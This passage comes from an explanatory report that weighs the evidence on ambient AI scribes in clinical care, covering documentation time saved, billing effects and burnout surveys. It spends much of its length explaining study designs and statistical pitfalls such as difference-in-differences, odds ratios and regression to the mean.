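| Time saved | 23 seconds per note with Nabla, no significant saving with DAX | 1.2 seconds per charting encounter |
| Use | About 30% of visits | 14.2% of summaries |

Clinicians with the summarizer ignored most of the summaries and saved almost no time, yet their task load and exhaustion scores improved nearly as much as those of physicians with a scribe. If the summarizer's whole effect came from clinicians expecting it to help or from disappointment in the control group, the same causes could explain about three quarters of the scribes' effect on task load and nearly all of their effect on exhaustion.

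That is probably too pessimistic. A summary can make a visit less stressful without making it shorter, so some of the improvement may be real. Expectation also doesn't easily explain an improvement from a tool that clinicians disliked. More of them would discourage colleagues from using it than would recommend it, by 22 percentage points, and 57.1% raised concerns about inaccuracies or other limitations. Still, the result makes it hard to fully trust the wellbeing scores reported for scribes. The burnout effect in Wisconsin was about twice the summarizer's (0.44 points against 0.20), which is some evidence that a scribe in regular use helps more.

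Clinicians' estimates of time are also unreliable. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed that a scribe had reduced their documentation time, but their beliefs were not associated overall with the changes in the logs. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot at one medical group, most clinicians reported saving hours of after-hours EHR time a week, whereas the logs showed that the heaviest users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day in notes. These figures measure different things, so misestimation may not explain the whole gap. The trials avoid this problem for time by measuring it from logs, but they can't measure burnout that way.

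Almost everyone in Wisconsin answered the surveys (99.7%), so missing answers can't explain the improvement there.

### Who was in the trials, and for how long

The UCLA trial lasted two months, over Thanksgiving and Christmas. The control group went through the same holidays, so the comparison is fair, but two months is too short to tell whether the benefits last. Clinicians may enjoy a new tool and then tire of it, or take months to learn to use it well. Use of the chart summarizer, for example, halved within three months. In the Wisconsin trial, the benefit did not fade over 24 weeks, although only the first 12 weeks included clinicians without a scribe for comparison.

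Vendors can also change their software during a trial without telling the researchers. The Wisconsin team checked every two weeks for sudden shifts in time spent on notes and use of the software, and found no drift in the software's performance, according to Consultant360.

Randomization makes the comparison fair among clinicians who enroll, but it can't show how a scribe would affect those who don't. Both trials recruited clinicians who were open to using one. After the Wisconsin trial, UW Health extended the scribe to 556 clinicians, who used it for 64.2% of the notes where it applied, compared with 71% in the trial. The similar rates suggest that the trial participants were not unusually keen, although the health system had not yet reached its target of 800 users. These rates don't show whether burnout also fell among the later users.

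Each trial also took place within one health system. In the Wisconsin trial, 98.1% of the patients preferred English and 88.4% were White. Speech recognizers make more errors with Black speakers, and scribes can repeat an interpreter's mistakes, so clinicians elsewhere may spend longer correcting drafts and save less time. Both trials covered only outpatient clinics.

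## Measuring the time saved in routine use

Most clinicians get an AI scribe because their employer offers one, and they choose which visits to use it for. Studies of routine use and of simulated visits report savings in documentation time from none to 69%. The clinics, users and products differ, but much of the variation comes from what researchers count as documentation. Clinicians with a scribe type less and read more, and some timing methods miss most of the reading.

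### One visit timed four ways

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the cough writes the note herself. She types steadily for 100 seconds during the visit and for 140 seconds after the patient leaves. With a scribe, she types nothing during the visit, then waits 20 seconds for the draft, reads it for 100 seconds and edits it for 60. These numbers are made up, but researchers have used every method in the table.

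| What the researcher counts | Without a scribe | With a scribe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time spent on the note, with a stopwatch | 240 s | 180 s | −25% |
| Typing only, from a video | 240 s | 60 s | −75% |
| Active time in the audit log | 240 s | 85 s | −65% |
| Time on the note after the patient has left | 140 s | 180 s | +29% |

The audit log figure assumes that she scrolls once every 20 seconds as she reads. Under Epic's five-second rule, the log then records only 25 of the 100 seconds of reading, so such logs probably overstate what a scribe saves. Other logs err in the opposite direction. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, the Singapore study, notes that a measure based on how long a note window stays open also counts time when the clinician is doing something else. Still, logs are the only practical way to time thousands of clinicians.

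An observer with a stopwatch can tell when a clinician is reading and when they are talking, but observers are expensive, so these studies are small. People may also work differently when watched. In a simulation, researchers can control which patients the clinicians see, but the clinicians don't face a full waiting room or interruptions. Asking clinicians is the cheapest method but the least reliable, since their estimates of time saved often don't match the logs.

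Some researchers calculate the time saved instead of measuring it. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers 248 notes totaling 54,140 words. Typing them at 52 words per minute would take 17.4 hours. Generating the drafts took 0.7 hours, and reading them would take 3.1. Clinicians also added 18,140 words to the drafts, which would take another 5.8 hours to type at the same speed. The saving is therefore about 45%, but only if clinicians would otherwise have typed every word without templates or dictation.

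### 8,581 clinicians at five health systems

The largest study of routine use, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, appeared in JAMA in April 2026. It analyzed the EHR logs of 8,581 outpatient clinicians at Mass General Brigham, Emory, Yale New Haven, UC San Francisco and UC Davis. Between June 2023 and August 2025, 1,809 of them got access to DAX Copilot, Abridge or Ambience. All 1,809 counted as adopters, however little they used the scribe.

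Note times can fall without a scribe, as they did in the UCLA trial. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which note time fell by 0.5 minutes per encounter among scribe users and by 0.3 minutes among colleagues who didn't use one.

Subtracting one group's change from the other's is called difference-in-differences. In the JAMA study, adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per eight hours of scheduled appointments, while that of the other clinicians rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours:

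effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

effect = (2.57 − 2.68) − (2.66 − 2.55) = −0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes

Rotenstein and colleagues' statistical model does the same thing but adjusts for clinicians starting in different months, each clinician's usual level and the number of visits. The estimated saving is 16.0 minutes.

| Outcome | Adopters before the scribe | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Share of baseline |
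|---|---|---|---|
| Total EHR time per eight scheduled hours | 442 min | −13.4 min (−17.7 to −9.1) | −3.0% |
| Documentation time per eight scheduled hours | 161 min | −16.0 min (−18.3 to −13.7) | −10.0% |
| EHR time outside scheduled hours, per eight scheduled hours | 212 min | −3.1 min (−6.8 to +0.5) | −1.5% |
| Visits per week | 28.2 | +0.49 (+0.17 to +0.81) | +1.7% |

The minutes saved are per eight hours of scheduled appointments, a detail missing from the JAMA article's own summary box. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* calls the reductions "daily," and some secondary reports give them per visit or per week. Saving 16 minutes per visit is impossible for most clinicians, because the Wisconsin primary care physicians described earlier spent only 8.4 minutes per visit on notes. At those physicians' pace of 15.1 visits per eight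 hours, the saving is about one minute per visit. Adopters in the JAMA study averaged 28 visits a week, which is less than two full clinic days at that pace, so a typical adopter would save about 30 minutes of documentation a week. Someone with five full clinic days would save 80. NEJM Clinician puts the saving in total EHR time at about two minutes per hour of clinical care. Medical specialists had been spending about 50 minutes in the EHR for each of those hours.

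Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues checked the months before adoption and found mostly similar trends. But clinicians opted in at four of the five sites, and that check can't rule out changes that happened just as they did so. For example, a clinician who asks for a scribe after a few bad months of charting would probably have improved somewhat without one.

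The results also depend on the adjustments. Simple subtraction gives a 26-minute reduction in total EHR time, about twice the model's 13.4, partly because it counts months before many adopters had started. Excluding Mass General Brigham, where 74% of the clinicians without a scribe worked, made the estimated benefits somewhat larger and the reduction in after-hours work statistically significant. That reduction was also significant in one alternative model. Scribes may well reduce after-hours work slightly, but by far less than the hours that clinicians report in surveys.

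### Who saves more, and how often they use it

Rotenstein and colleagues reported results for several groups of clinicians. The table shows each group's saving in documentation time as a share of the time its adopters spent on documentation before adoption.

| Group | Adopters | Before, per eight scheduled hours | Effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 509 | 181 min | −26.9 min | −15% |
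| Medical specialties | 1,080 | 157 min | −12.5 min | −8% |
| Surgical specialties | 220 | 125 min | −7.0 min | −6% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 198 | 195 min | −27.6 min | −14% |
| Attending physicians | 1,574 | 151 min | −13.3 min | −9% |
| Women | 1,047 | 185 min | −19.9 min | −11% |
| Men | 762 | 127 min | −10.8 min | −9% |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 577 | 171 min | −27.3 min | −16% |
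| Used it less, or use unknown | 1,232 | 157 min | −9.8 min | −6% |

Women saved nearly twice as many minutes as men, mostly because they had been spending much longer on notes. As a share of their earlier time, the savings were similar. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved more than physicians, both in minutes and as a share of earlier time. They also spent 19.7 fewer minutes in the EHR outside scheduled hours, while attending physicians saved no time there.

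Resident physicians had the largest savings in the study, 94 minutes of documentation and 114 minutes of total EHR time. I would disregard these figures because only 37 residents had a scribe, and in the unadjusted data total EHR time fell slightly more among the residents without one.

Frequent users saved almost three times as much documentation time as other users. Rotenstein and colleagues report that only about 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits, but that figure includes the 452 adopters whose use was unknown as infrequent users. Among adopters with usage data, the share was 43%.

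Most of the difference between frequent and infrequent users may come from how many visits they recorded. If we assume that frequent users recorded 75% of their visits and the others 25%, a fully recorded day would save 27.3 / 0.75 = 36 minutes for the first group and 9.8 / 0.25 = 39 minutes for the second. The scribe would then save both groups about the same amount of time per recorded visit, between a fifth and a quarter of documentation time, close to the 23% per scribed note estimated from the Wisconsin trial.

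*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 University of Chicago clinicians who volunteered to use Abridge for three months with 478 who did not. The study gave the most weight to clinicians who could plausibly have been in either group, based on their specialty, sex, workload and earlier note times. Time in notes was 15.9% lower with the scribe, or 1.8 minutes per appointment. The volunteers used it in 48.3% of their encounters. If note time for their other visits didn't change, the saving per recorded visit would be about 33%, almost the same as the 32% calculated for Nabla in the UCLA trial.

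In Chicago, the quarter of users who recorded more than 80% of their appointments cut their median time in notes from 10.5 to 6.8 minutes. The next quarter, who recorded 42% to 80%, saved half a minute, and the lower two quarters saved almost nothing. But the heaviest users already had the longest notes, so a hospital that required everyone to record every visit should expect smaller savings. The Chicago study also left out volunteers who never used the software, whereas the JAMA study included them. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of Cleveland Clinic's rollout, notes that studies define "adoption" differently. This difference alone can make the same product look better in one study than in another.

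### Emergency departments, stopwatches and a simulated clinic

Emergency physicians often finish notes during the shift, so a scribe could affect their day differently. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,344 encounters with 100 attending physicians at Stanford, who could use DAX Copilot whenever they chose. After adjustment for the patient's age, the urgency of the case and other factors, physicians spent 72.6 fewer seconds per encounter on documentation during the shift when they used the scribe, a 28% reduction. Using it for every patient in a 20-patient shift would save 24 minutes. But physicians used it for only 18.2% of encounters, which would save a little over four minutes per shift.

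Frequent and infrequent users at Stanford saved about the same time per recorded encounter (71.6 and 64.2 seconds). This fits the arithmetic above, because the Stanford figures cover only encounters with a scribe, while the JAMA figures are averages over all visits. Savings varied more with the type of work than with the amount of use. They were largest when physicians saw patients by video and smallest in the triage area, where conversations are short and interruptions frequent.

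Physicians at Stanford used the scribe for younger and less urgent patients, and 30% of encounters with it were by video, compared with 10% of those without it. The adjustment accounts for these differences, but not for physicians choosing to use the scribe when they expected an easy case. Preiksaitis and colleagues tested for this by randomly reshuffling which of each physician's encounters counted as having had a scribe. The effect disappeared, but it would have done so even if easy cases had caused it, because reshuffling also breaks any link between the scribe and easy cases. Their better check was to look at time spent on orders and the inbox, which a note-writing tool shouldn't change much. Those times were about the same with and without the scribe, and they should have been lower with it if physicians had saved it for simple cases.

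*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of a network of emergency departments, found no time saving. Across all notes, clinicians spent 22 fewer seconds editing each AI-assisted note than each conventional one, but faster writers had probably used the scribe more. When the study compared 164 clinicians' AI-assisted notes with their own conventional notes, the median difference was about 10 seconds in favor of the conventional notes, with an interval from one minute faster with AI to a minute and a half slower. The typical clinician spent about 19 minutes editing a note, compared with roughly four minutes per encounter at Stanford, so the two studies clearly weren't timing the same thing.

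In Singapore, observers used a standardized timing sheet to follow nine clinicians through one session with the hospital's own scribe and one without. Documentation time, including checking the draft and copying it into the EHR by hand, fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, or 15%, and seven of the nine clinicians got faster. The researchers deliberately chose experienced users, and the clinicians chose which sessions the observers would attend. The result is only just significant (P = 0.04), and a simpler analysis that ignored which clinician saw which patient gave P = 0.07.

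*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 69% saving. The researchers filmed nine primary care physicians in Toronto, who each saw four simulated patients, two with a scribe and two without. Documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the encounter, but this measure counted typing, handwriting and pasting the draft, and left out reading and waiting. The whole encounter, including finishing the note, took 923 seconds without a scribe and 861 with one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians also could not use the shortcuts that insert standard text, which made typing slower than it would be in a real clinic.

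The table puts these results in seconds per visit, using 15.1 visits per eight hours for the JAMA study.

| Study | What the researchers timed | Saving per visit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Note time in logs, averaged over all visits | 64 s | 10% |
| Pearlman and colleagues | Note time in logs, averaged over all visits | 108 s | 16% |
| Preiksaitis and colleagues | Note time during the shift, in logs | 73 s | 28% |
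| Emergency department network | Editing time, same clinicians compared | None | None |
| Singapore | All computer time, by observers | 48 s | 15% |
| Murray and colleagues | Typing, handwriting and pasting, on video | 228 s | 69% |
| Murray and colleagues | The whole encounter, on video | 62 s (not significant) | 7% |

Apart from the Toronto typing figure, the savings are all under two minutes, and several are close to one. The percentages vary more because a minute is 25% of a four-minute emergency note but only 10% of a ten-minute clinic note. Reviews that pool percentages or standardized effects hide how many minutes were saved. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a pooled reduction in documentation time of 0.72 standard deviations, whereas the 16 minutes saved in the JAMA study is about 0.15 standard deviations.

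Evidence from hospital wards is thinner. Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 study of several hospital sites and professions, which found a lower documentation burden with a scribe. The study compared the periods before and after staff began using the scribe, so they may have got faster for other reasons.

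### Where the freed minutes go

In the JAMA study, documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes and total EHR time by 13.4, so time on other EHR work rose by about 2.6 minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used the extra time to check notes, answer messages or deal with test results, but did not measure this. Pearlman and colleagues found no such shift in Chicago, where total EHR time fell by 2.4 minutes per appointment, more than the 1.8-minute fall in note time.

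Checking the draft uses up some of the time saved, and much of this checking happens after the patient has left. In the Toronto simulation, physicians needed 155 seconds to finish after the conversation without a scribe and 209 seconds with one. This increase fell just short of statistical significance in the researchers' test, which compared the time as a share of the encounter. With a scribe, physicians did not type during the visit, but afterwards they had to wait for the draft, scroll through it and correct it. At Stanford, note-writing after the shift rose by 9 seconds per encounter, possibly also because of checking.

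I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes primary care practices in Massachusetts that combined AI drafts with a virtual scribe, a person who did some of this work remotely. Within 50 days, work outside clinic hours fell by 41.7%, according to *Large Language Models in Surgery*. The human helper is a plausible reason why this drop was far larger than in the JAMA study, but employing one brings back the staffing costs that AI scribes were meant to avoid.

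AI scribes may more reliably help clinicians finish notes sooner than reduce the time they spend on them. In the emergency department network, clinicians completed notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients who were admitted or kept for observation, and 6.0 hours earlier for those sent home, so the next doctor had the note when she needed it, even though editing took as long as before. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that clinicians at the Philadelphia-based system closed charts up to 39% faster and did up to 16.6% less after-hours work. "Up to" means these are the best results, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians. In Chicago, the volunteers' median time to close a chart fell from 24.4 to 17.3 hours, but after weighting there was no significant difference from the comparison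 group.

Some of the time saved goes to patients. In Singapore, clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe and 69.6% without it. Since consultations were slightly shorter with the scribe, this added only about 24 seconds of eye contact. Total time per patient, including preparation and paperwork, did not change significantly, so these clinicians could not have seen more patients.

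Longer notes can also shift work to whoever reads them next. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports on a study in which scribes modestly reduced the median time spent on notes but made the notes longer. Preiksaitis and colleagues found that notes at Stanford got shorter by 690 characters, or about 115 words, which saves each colleague who reads one roughly half a minute. They didn't assess quality, so they can't say whether the notes were shorter because physicians dropped template text or because the scribe missed clinical details.

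### More visits and higher bills

In the JAMA study, weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others, so the adopters' extra half a visit per week reflects a smaller decline. None of the five health systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of clinicians' comments, some clinicians say that a scribe did not help them see more patients, and many value it more for billing and completeness.

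Rotenstein and colleagues used Medicare's 2025 rates to estimate the extra revenue from office visits at $167 per adopter per month (interval $87 to $248), which they call a conservative lower bound. That would cover a $99 monthly subscription but not the more expensive ones. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that a commentary published with the study warned against judging the financial benefit by visits alone.

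A clinic can also earn more from each visit. Medicare bases its payments on relative value units (RVUs), which reflect the work and costs of each service. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who had access to a scribe with 867 who did not. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs per week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. They had 0.80 more visits a week and billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit. At 28 visits a week, the higher billing per visit would add about 1.1 RVUs, or 60% of the gain, although the estimates come from separate models and don't add up exactly. The university also supplied 552 of the adopters in the JAMA study, so the two results aren't independent.

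Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims, but this is weak evidence that the higher bills were justified, because insurers don't check most claims against the note. Holmgren and colleagues call for further research into whether the extra RVUs reflect more care, more accurate coding, or upcoding, meaning billing for more than the visit justified.

After the visit with the coughing woman, a hurried doctor might write only "cough, stop lisinopril." A scribe would also record the high blood pressure, the swollen ankles and the choice between two drugs. The doctor did consider all of these, and the fuller note could support a higher payment. But wrongly recording the sister's asthma as the patient's could also raise the payment, so it can be hard to tell whether an increase comes from fuller notes or from errors.

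Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, collect other examples, mostly from vendors and their customers. According to figures published by Abridge, Riverside Health in Virginia reported 11% more RVUs for physicians' work and 14% more diagnoses that raise insurers' risk scores. In a 2024 study at Texas Oncology, the number of documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Northwestern Medicine's clinicians billed more high-level visits with DAX, according to a report by Microsoft and Northwestern. Vendors have a reason to publicize gains like these, so the examples probably overstate what an average clinic would earn.

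Who gets the money depends on how the insurer pays. Under traditional fee-for-service plans, a clinic earns more for a more complex visit. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member, adjusted for how ill the recorded diagnoses make the member appear. Extra diagnoses therefore raise the insurer's income, and the clinic benefits only if its contract gives it a share.

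Insurers have started to respond. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically paying many claims for the two highest levels of office visit one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. Dai and colleagues expect more audits and lower base rates as scribes spread. Clinics that adopt late could then face the lower rates without having had the extra income.

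## Measuring burnout and explaining the change

Clinicians who use AI scribes often report feeling much better about their work, even where EHR logs show they save only about a minute per visit. Most of these reports come from surveys the same clinicians filled in before and after they got the software. Hospitals can easily run such surveys during a rollout, but the answers may change for reasons unrelated to the scribe.

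### Six health systems over 30 days

In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) analyzed surveys that 263 clinicians at six US health systems completed before they started using Abridge and again after 30 days. One system left out the burnout question, so the main result covers 186 clinicians. The question offers five answers, and the researchers counted everyone who chose the third ("I am beginning to burn out") or a more severe one as burned out. That share fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, a drop of about 24 people. The share who chose one of the two most severe answers fell from 18.4% to 12.2%.

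The average answer moved by only about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale. The change in the burnout rate looks bigger because many clinicians were close to the cutoff, and anyone who moved from the third answer to the second no longer counted as burned out.

The study had no control group, so its 13-point drop in burnout includes the effects of everything else that happened to these clinicians in those 30 days. One likely contributor is regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a physician feels burned out in one month out of four and volunteers for a scribe during a bad month. Three times out of four, she will feel better at the next survey whether or not the scribe works. The participants did start with more burnout than US physicians overall, 43.2% of whom had at least one symptom in the American Medical Association's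 survey for 2024. That is consistent with regression to the mean, although outpatient clinicians may simply have more burnout. The national decline in burnout can't explain much of the drop, since it was five points over a whole year.

Missing answers are another problem. Of the 451 clinicians who enrolled, 272 completed both surveys, and those who stopped using the scribe were probably less likely to answer the second one. If the missing 40% had no change in burnout, the drop across everyone who enrolled would be about 8 points instead of 13. If some of them felt worse, the drop would be smaller still.

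The survey may also have encouraged favorable answers. The second questionnaire put the words "With Abridge" in front of its questions, the answers were not anonymous, and the vendor sent the survey at five of the six systems. One author works for Abridge, though the two researchers who did the analysis took no money from the company. The study is good evidence that clinicians who kept going felt better after a month, but weak evidence of how much of the improvement came from the scribe.

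### Thirteen points and an odds ratio of 0.26

Olson and colleagues also describe their result as 74% lower odds of burnout, which is easy to misread as 74% fewer burned-out clinicians. Odds are the share who are burned out divided by the share who are not:

odds before = 0.519 / 0.481 = 1.08

odds after = 0.388 / 0.612 = 0.63

odds ratio = 0.63 / 1.08 = 0.59

On these figures, the odds of burnout fell by 41% and the share of burned-out clinicians fell by 25%. The published odds ratio is 0.26, a 74% fall, because the statistical model gives each clinician a separate starting level and estimates how one person's odds change. Clinicians far from the cutoff rarely cross it, even if their odds change a lot. The table shows three invented clinicians whose odds all fall by 74%.

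| Clinician | Odds before | Chance of burnout before | Odds after | Chance of burnout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always burned out | 50 | 98% | 13 | 93% |
| Borderline | 1 | 50% | 0.26 | 21% |
| Almost never burned out | 0.02 | 2% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Average of the three | | 50% | | 38% |

The average falls by 12 points, close to the real result of 13. The odds ratio of 0.26 correctly estimates what the model measures, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its staff might feel better needs the 13-point figure.

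### Smaller falls and a pooled average

The 2026 meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes several similar studies. The table also includes the Hawaii Pacific Health pilot from *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. The numbers of clinicians at Akron and Sutter are calculated from the totals and response rates in the meta-analysis.

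| Where | Clinicians | Time between surveys | Burned out before | Burned out after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutter Health | 57 | 12 weeks | 42.1% | 35.1% | 7.0 |
| Hawaii Pacific Health | 79 | 3 months | 59.5% | 50.6% | 8.9 |
| Six health systems (Olson and colleagues) | 186 | 30 days | 51.9% | 38.8% | 13.1 |
| Mass General Brigham | 265 | 42 days | 50.6% | 29.4% | 21.2 |
| Akron Children's Hospital | 51 | 6 months | 54.9% | 33.3% | 21.6 |
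| An academic medical center | 35 | 3 months | 69% | 43% | 26 |

Burnout fell in every study, but the studies used different questionnaires and none compared burnout against a control group. Sarraf and Ghasempour (2025), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*, found that all six of the before-and-after studies they reviewed also lacked such a control group.

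In Hawaii, heavy users spent 21% less time on notes, but the researchers found no significant change in burnout (P = 0.34). The number of burned-out clinicians fell from 47 to 40, and the test treated the two surveys as if different people had answered them, which lost the advantage of asking the same people twice. With 79 clinicians, a test like this would detect a true fall of 13 percentage points less than half the time. The Hawaiian result is compatible with no effect and also with an effect as large as the one in the larger study at six health systems.

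The meta-analysis combined three studies of work exhaustion, measured from 0 to 4. On average, exhaustion fell by 0.35 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to −0.12. The prediction interval ran from −1.03 to +0.33, so exhaustion at the next hospital could plausibly rise. These formulas give the two intervals:

confidence interval = average ± 4.30 × standard error

prediction interval = average ± 12.71 × √(standard error² + variance between studies)

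The multipliers are large because there are only three studies. With many studies, both would be close to 2. Here the standard error was 0.0538 and the estimated variance between studies was zero:

−0.35 ± 12.71 × 0.0538 = −1.03 to +0.33

The interval therefore crosses zero because there are so few studies, not because their results disagree. With the same standard error from many studies, it would run from about −0.46 to −0.24. But the estimate of zero variance isn't reassuring, because three studies are too few to show how much the effect differs between hospitals.

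The choice of studies is a bigger weakness. One of the three tested an LLM that drafts replies to patients' messages, which isn't a scribe. A separate calculation combined the studies from the six systems, Mass General Brigham and Akron, and gave an odds ratio for burnout of 0.47, with a prediction interval from 0.06 to 3.82 (1 means no effect). If these three studies overstate the benefit because they lack a control group, their average does too. The reviewers rated the certainty of the burnout evidence as low.

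### Relief without many minutes

A scribe might reduce strain without saving much time because it changes what the clinician has to do during the visit. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania before they used DAX Copilot for five weeks, and 37 of them afterwards. Agreement that documentation distracted them while they talked with patients fell from 5.67 to 2.27 out of 7, and 30 of the 37 moved to disagreeing.

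Clinicians' attention to patients also improved by outside measures, as observers in Singapore saw them look at their patients for more of the consultation. It is less clear whether patients notice. In Hawaii, clinicians' ratings of their own ability to give undivided attention rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Among patients of heavy users, the share who said that the clinician had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2%, which could easily be chance. That share was already so high at the start that the survey had little room to show an improvement.

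A scribe also leaves the clinician with less to remember between the visit and the note. One Pennsylvania clinician said the time saved might be small, but not having to rely on memory relieved a significant mental burden. Another felt more motivated to finish a note right away because it was no longer such heavy work. The Pennsylvania group closed 72.4% of appointments on the same day, up from 66.2%, so fewer unfinished notes were waiting in the evening.

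Interviews support the distinction between saving time and reducing strain. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 Stanford physicians, including two who had dropped out of the pilot. All 16 comments on mental effort were favorable, but 13 of the 45 comments on time were negative. One physician said, "I don't know if it saved time, but it saved anxiety." The interviews are useful for learning how a scribe might help, but not for estimating how many clinicians it helps, because fewer than half of those invited took part and talkative people contribute more comments.

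Lisa Rotenstein, who led the JAMA study of five health systems, similarly says in TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* that she values being able to look at and listen to her patients without worrying about missing a detail.

If relief during visits explains the change, it seems to affect burnout less than it affects the strain of writing notes. At the six health systems, that strain fell by 2.64 points out of 10 and burnout by 0.47. In Hawaii, the mental demand of note-writing fell from 12.3 to 6.6 out of 20, while the burnout score hardly changed. This would make sense if notes are only one of many causes of burnout, as the survey by Kroth and colleagues suggested. None of these researchers reports whether burnout fell most among the clinicians whose attention improved most, which would test the explanation more directly.

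Clinicians may also lose some of the relief when they check the draft. At Stanford, 36 of the 45 comments on putting the note together were negative, mostly about editing. None of the 21 studies in the meta-analysis used a validated questionnaire to measure the effort of checking the AI's draft.

### Expectation, novelty and volunteers

Participants' expectations could inflate the results of these surveys, as they could in the trials. Before using the scribe, the Pennsylvania group rated their agreement that it could make a meaningful and positive difference to their workflow at an average of 6.02 out of 7. After five weeks, the average was 6.08.

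However, they didn't rate everything higher afterwards. They felt no more able to see extra patients (3.26 before, 3.11 after), and 13 were unlikely to recommend the scribe, the same number as were keen to. General enthusiasm would probably have raised these answers too. The strongest evidence that expectation plays a role comes from a separate study, the UCLA trial, where exhaustion improved among clinicians given a chart summarizer they hardly used.

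When the second survey comes after 30 days, a fall in burnout may reflect the novelty of the tool. But burnout also fell at Akron after six months, and the benefit in the Wisconsin trial lasted 24 weeks. A benefit that lasts half a year is not due to novelty alone, although it could still fade later.

The use of volunteers may explain more of the difference between studies. Digital health leaders recruited the clinicians at the six health systems, and the Pennsylvania team looked for interested clinicians and took nominations from department heads. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) surveyed 598 GPs and found that 70% of those who worked five or six clinical sessions a week had used a scribe, compared with 45% of those who worked four or fewer. Busy clinicians have more notes to write and therefore more to gain, so even a real fall in burnout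 among volunteers could overstate the benefit for other clinicians.

On a cautious reading, scribes reduce strain, and probably burnout, but by less than the 13- to 26-point drops in the before-and-after surveys.

### Treating a symptom

Critics can fairly object that scribes make a bad system more bearable without changing it. Olson and colleagues trace much of the growth in EHR work to health care reform, patient portals, telehealth, patients' access to their notes and rules that require doctors to enter orders by computer. A scribe removes none of these. Insurers still want long notes, and software that produces text with little effort could reduce the pressure on them to ask for shorter ones. Notes grew by 7% among heavy users in Hawaii, and the total length of the Pennsylvania clinicians' notes grew by 15.5% after adjustment.

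Employers could also fill the freed time with patients, as some US physicians cited by Derksen and colleagues feared. The six-system survey counted clinicians' willingness to fit in an urgent patient as a benefit. That willingness rose slightly, but the number of extra patients they thought they could see did not. The JAMA study found a saving of 16 minutes of documentation per eight hours of appointments. One extra visit a day, at the pace of the Wisconsin primary care physicians, would take 32 minutes, twice the time saved, plus any time spent answering that patient's messages.

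But employers decide how to use the time saved, and some have not required more visits. Cleveland Clinic did not ask clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe, according to MedCity News' *Ambient Scribes Improve Clinician Retention, Cleveland Clinic Research Shows* (2026). Its associate chief medical information officer, Eric Boose, said that the software's billing suggestions helped to cover the cost. None of the five systems in the JAMA study required more visits either. Relieving exhaustion is worthwhile even if it is only a symptom, and a hospital can buy scribes and also shorten its note templates.

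The reply holds only while the employer keeps the bargain. A hospital under financial pressure can change its booking rules in a week, whereas insurers' documentation rules may take years to change. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a scribe as a burnout program, though a weak reason to refuse one.

### Who gains little, and who stops

Clinicians who already have a fast way of writing notes have the least to gain. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes an academic health system that gave everyone access at once. By the end of the study, about half had tried the scribe, and it had written 20.1% of all visit notes. Some who stopped said that editing took longer than their old routine, or that they normally copied the previous note forward, which the scribe could not do. Others said that the drafts were wordy or contained errors,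 or that the software could not handle patients with too many problems. Some of those who never started had no Apple device, and others did not know the tool existed.

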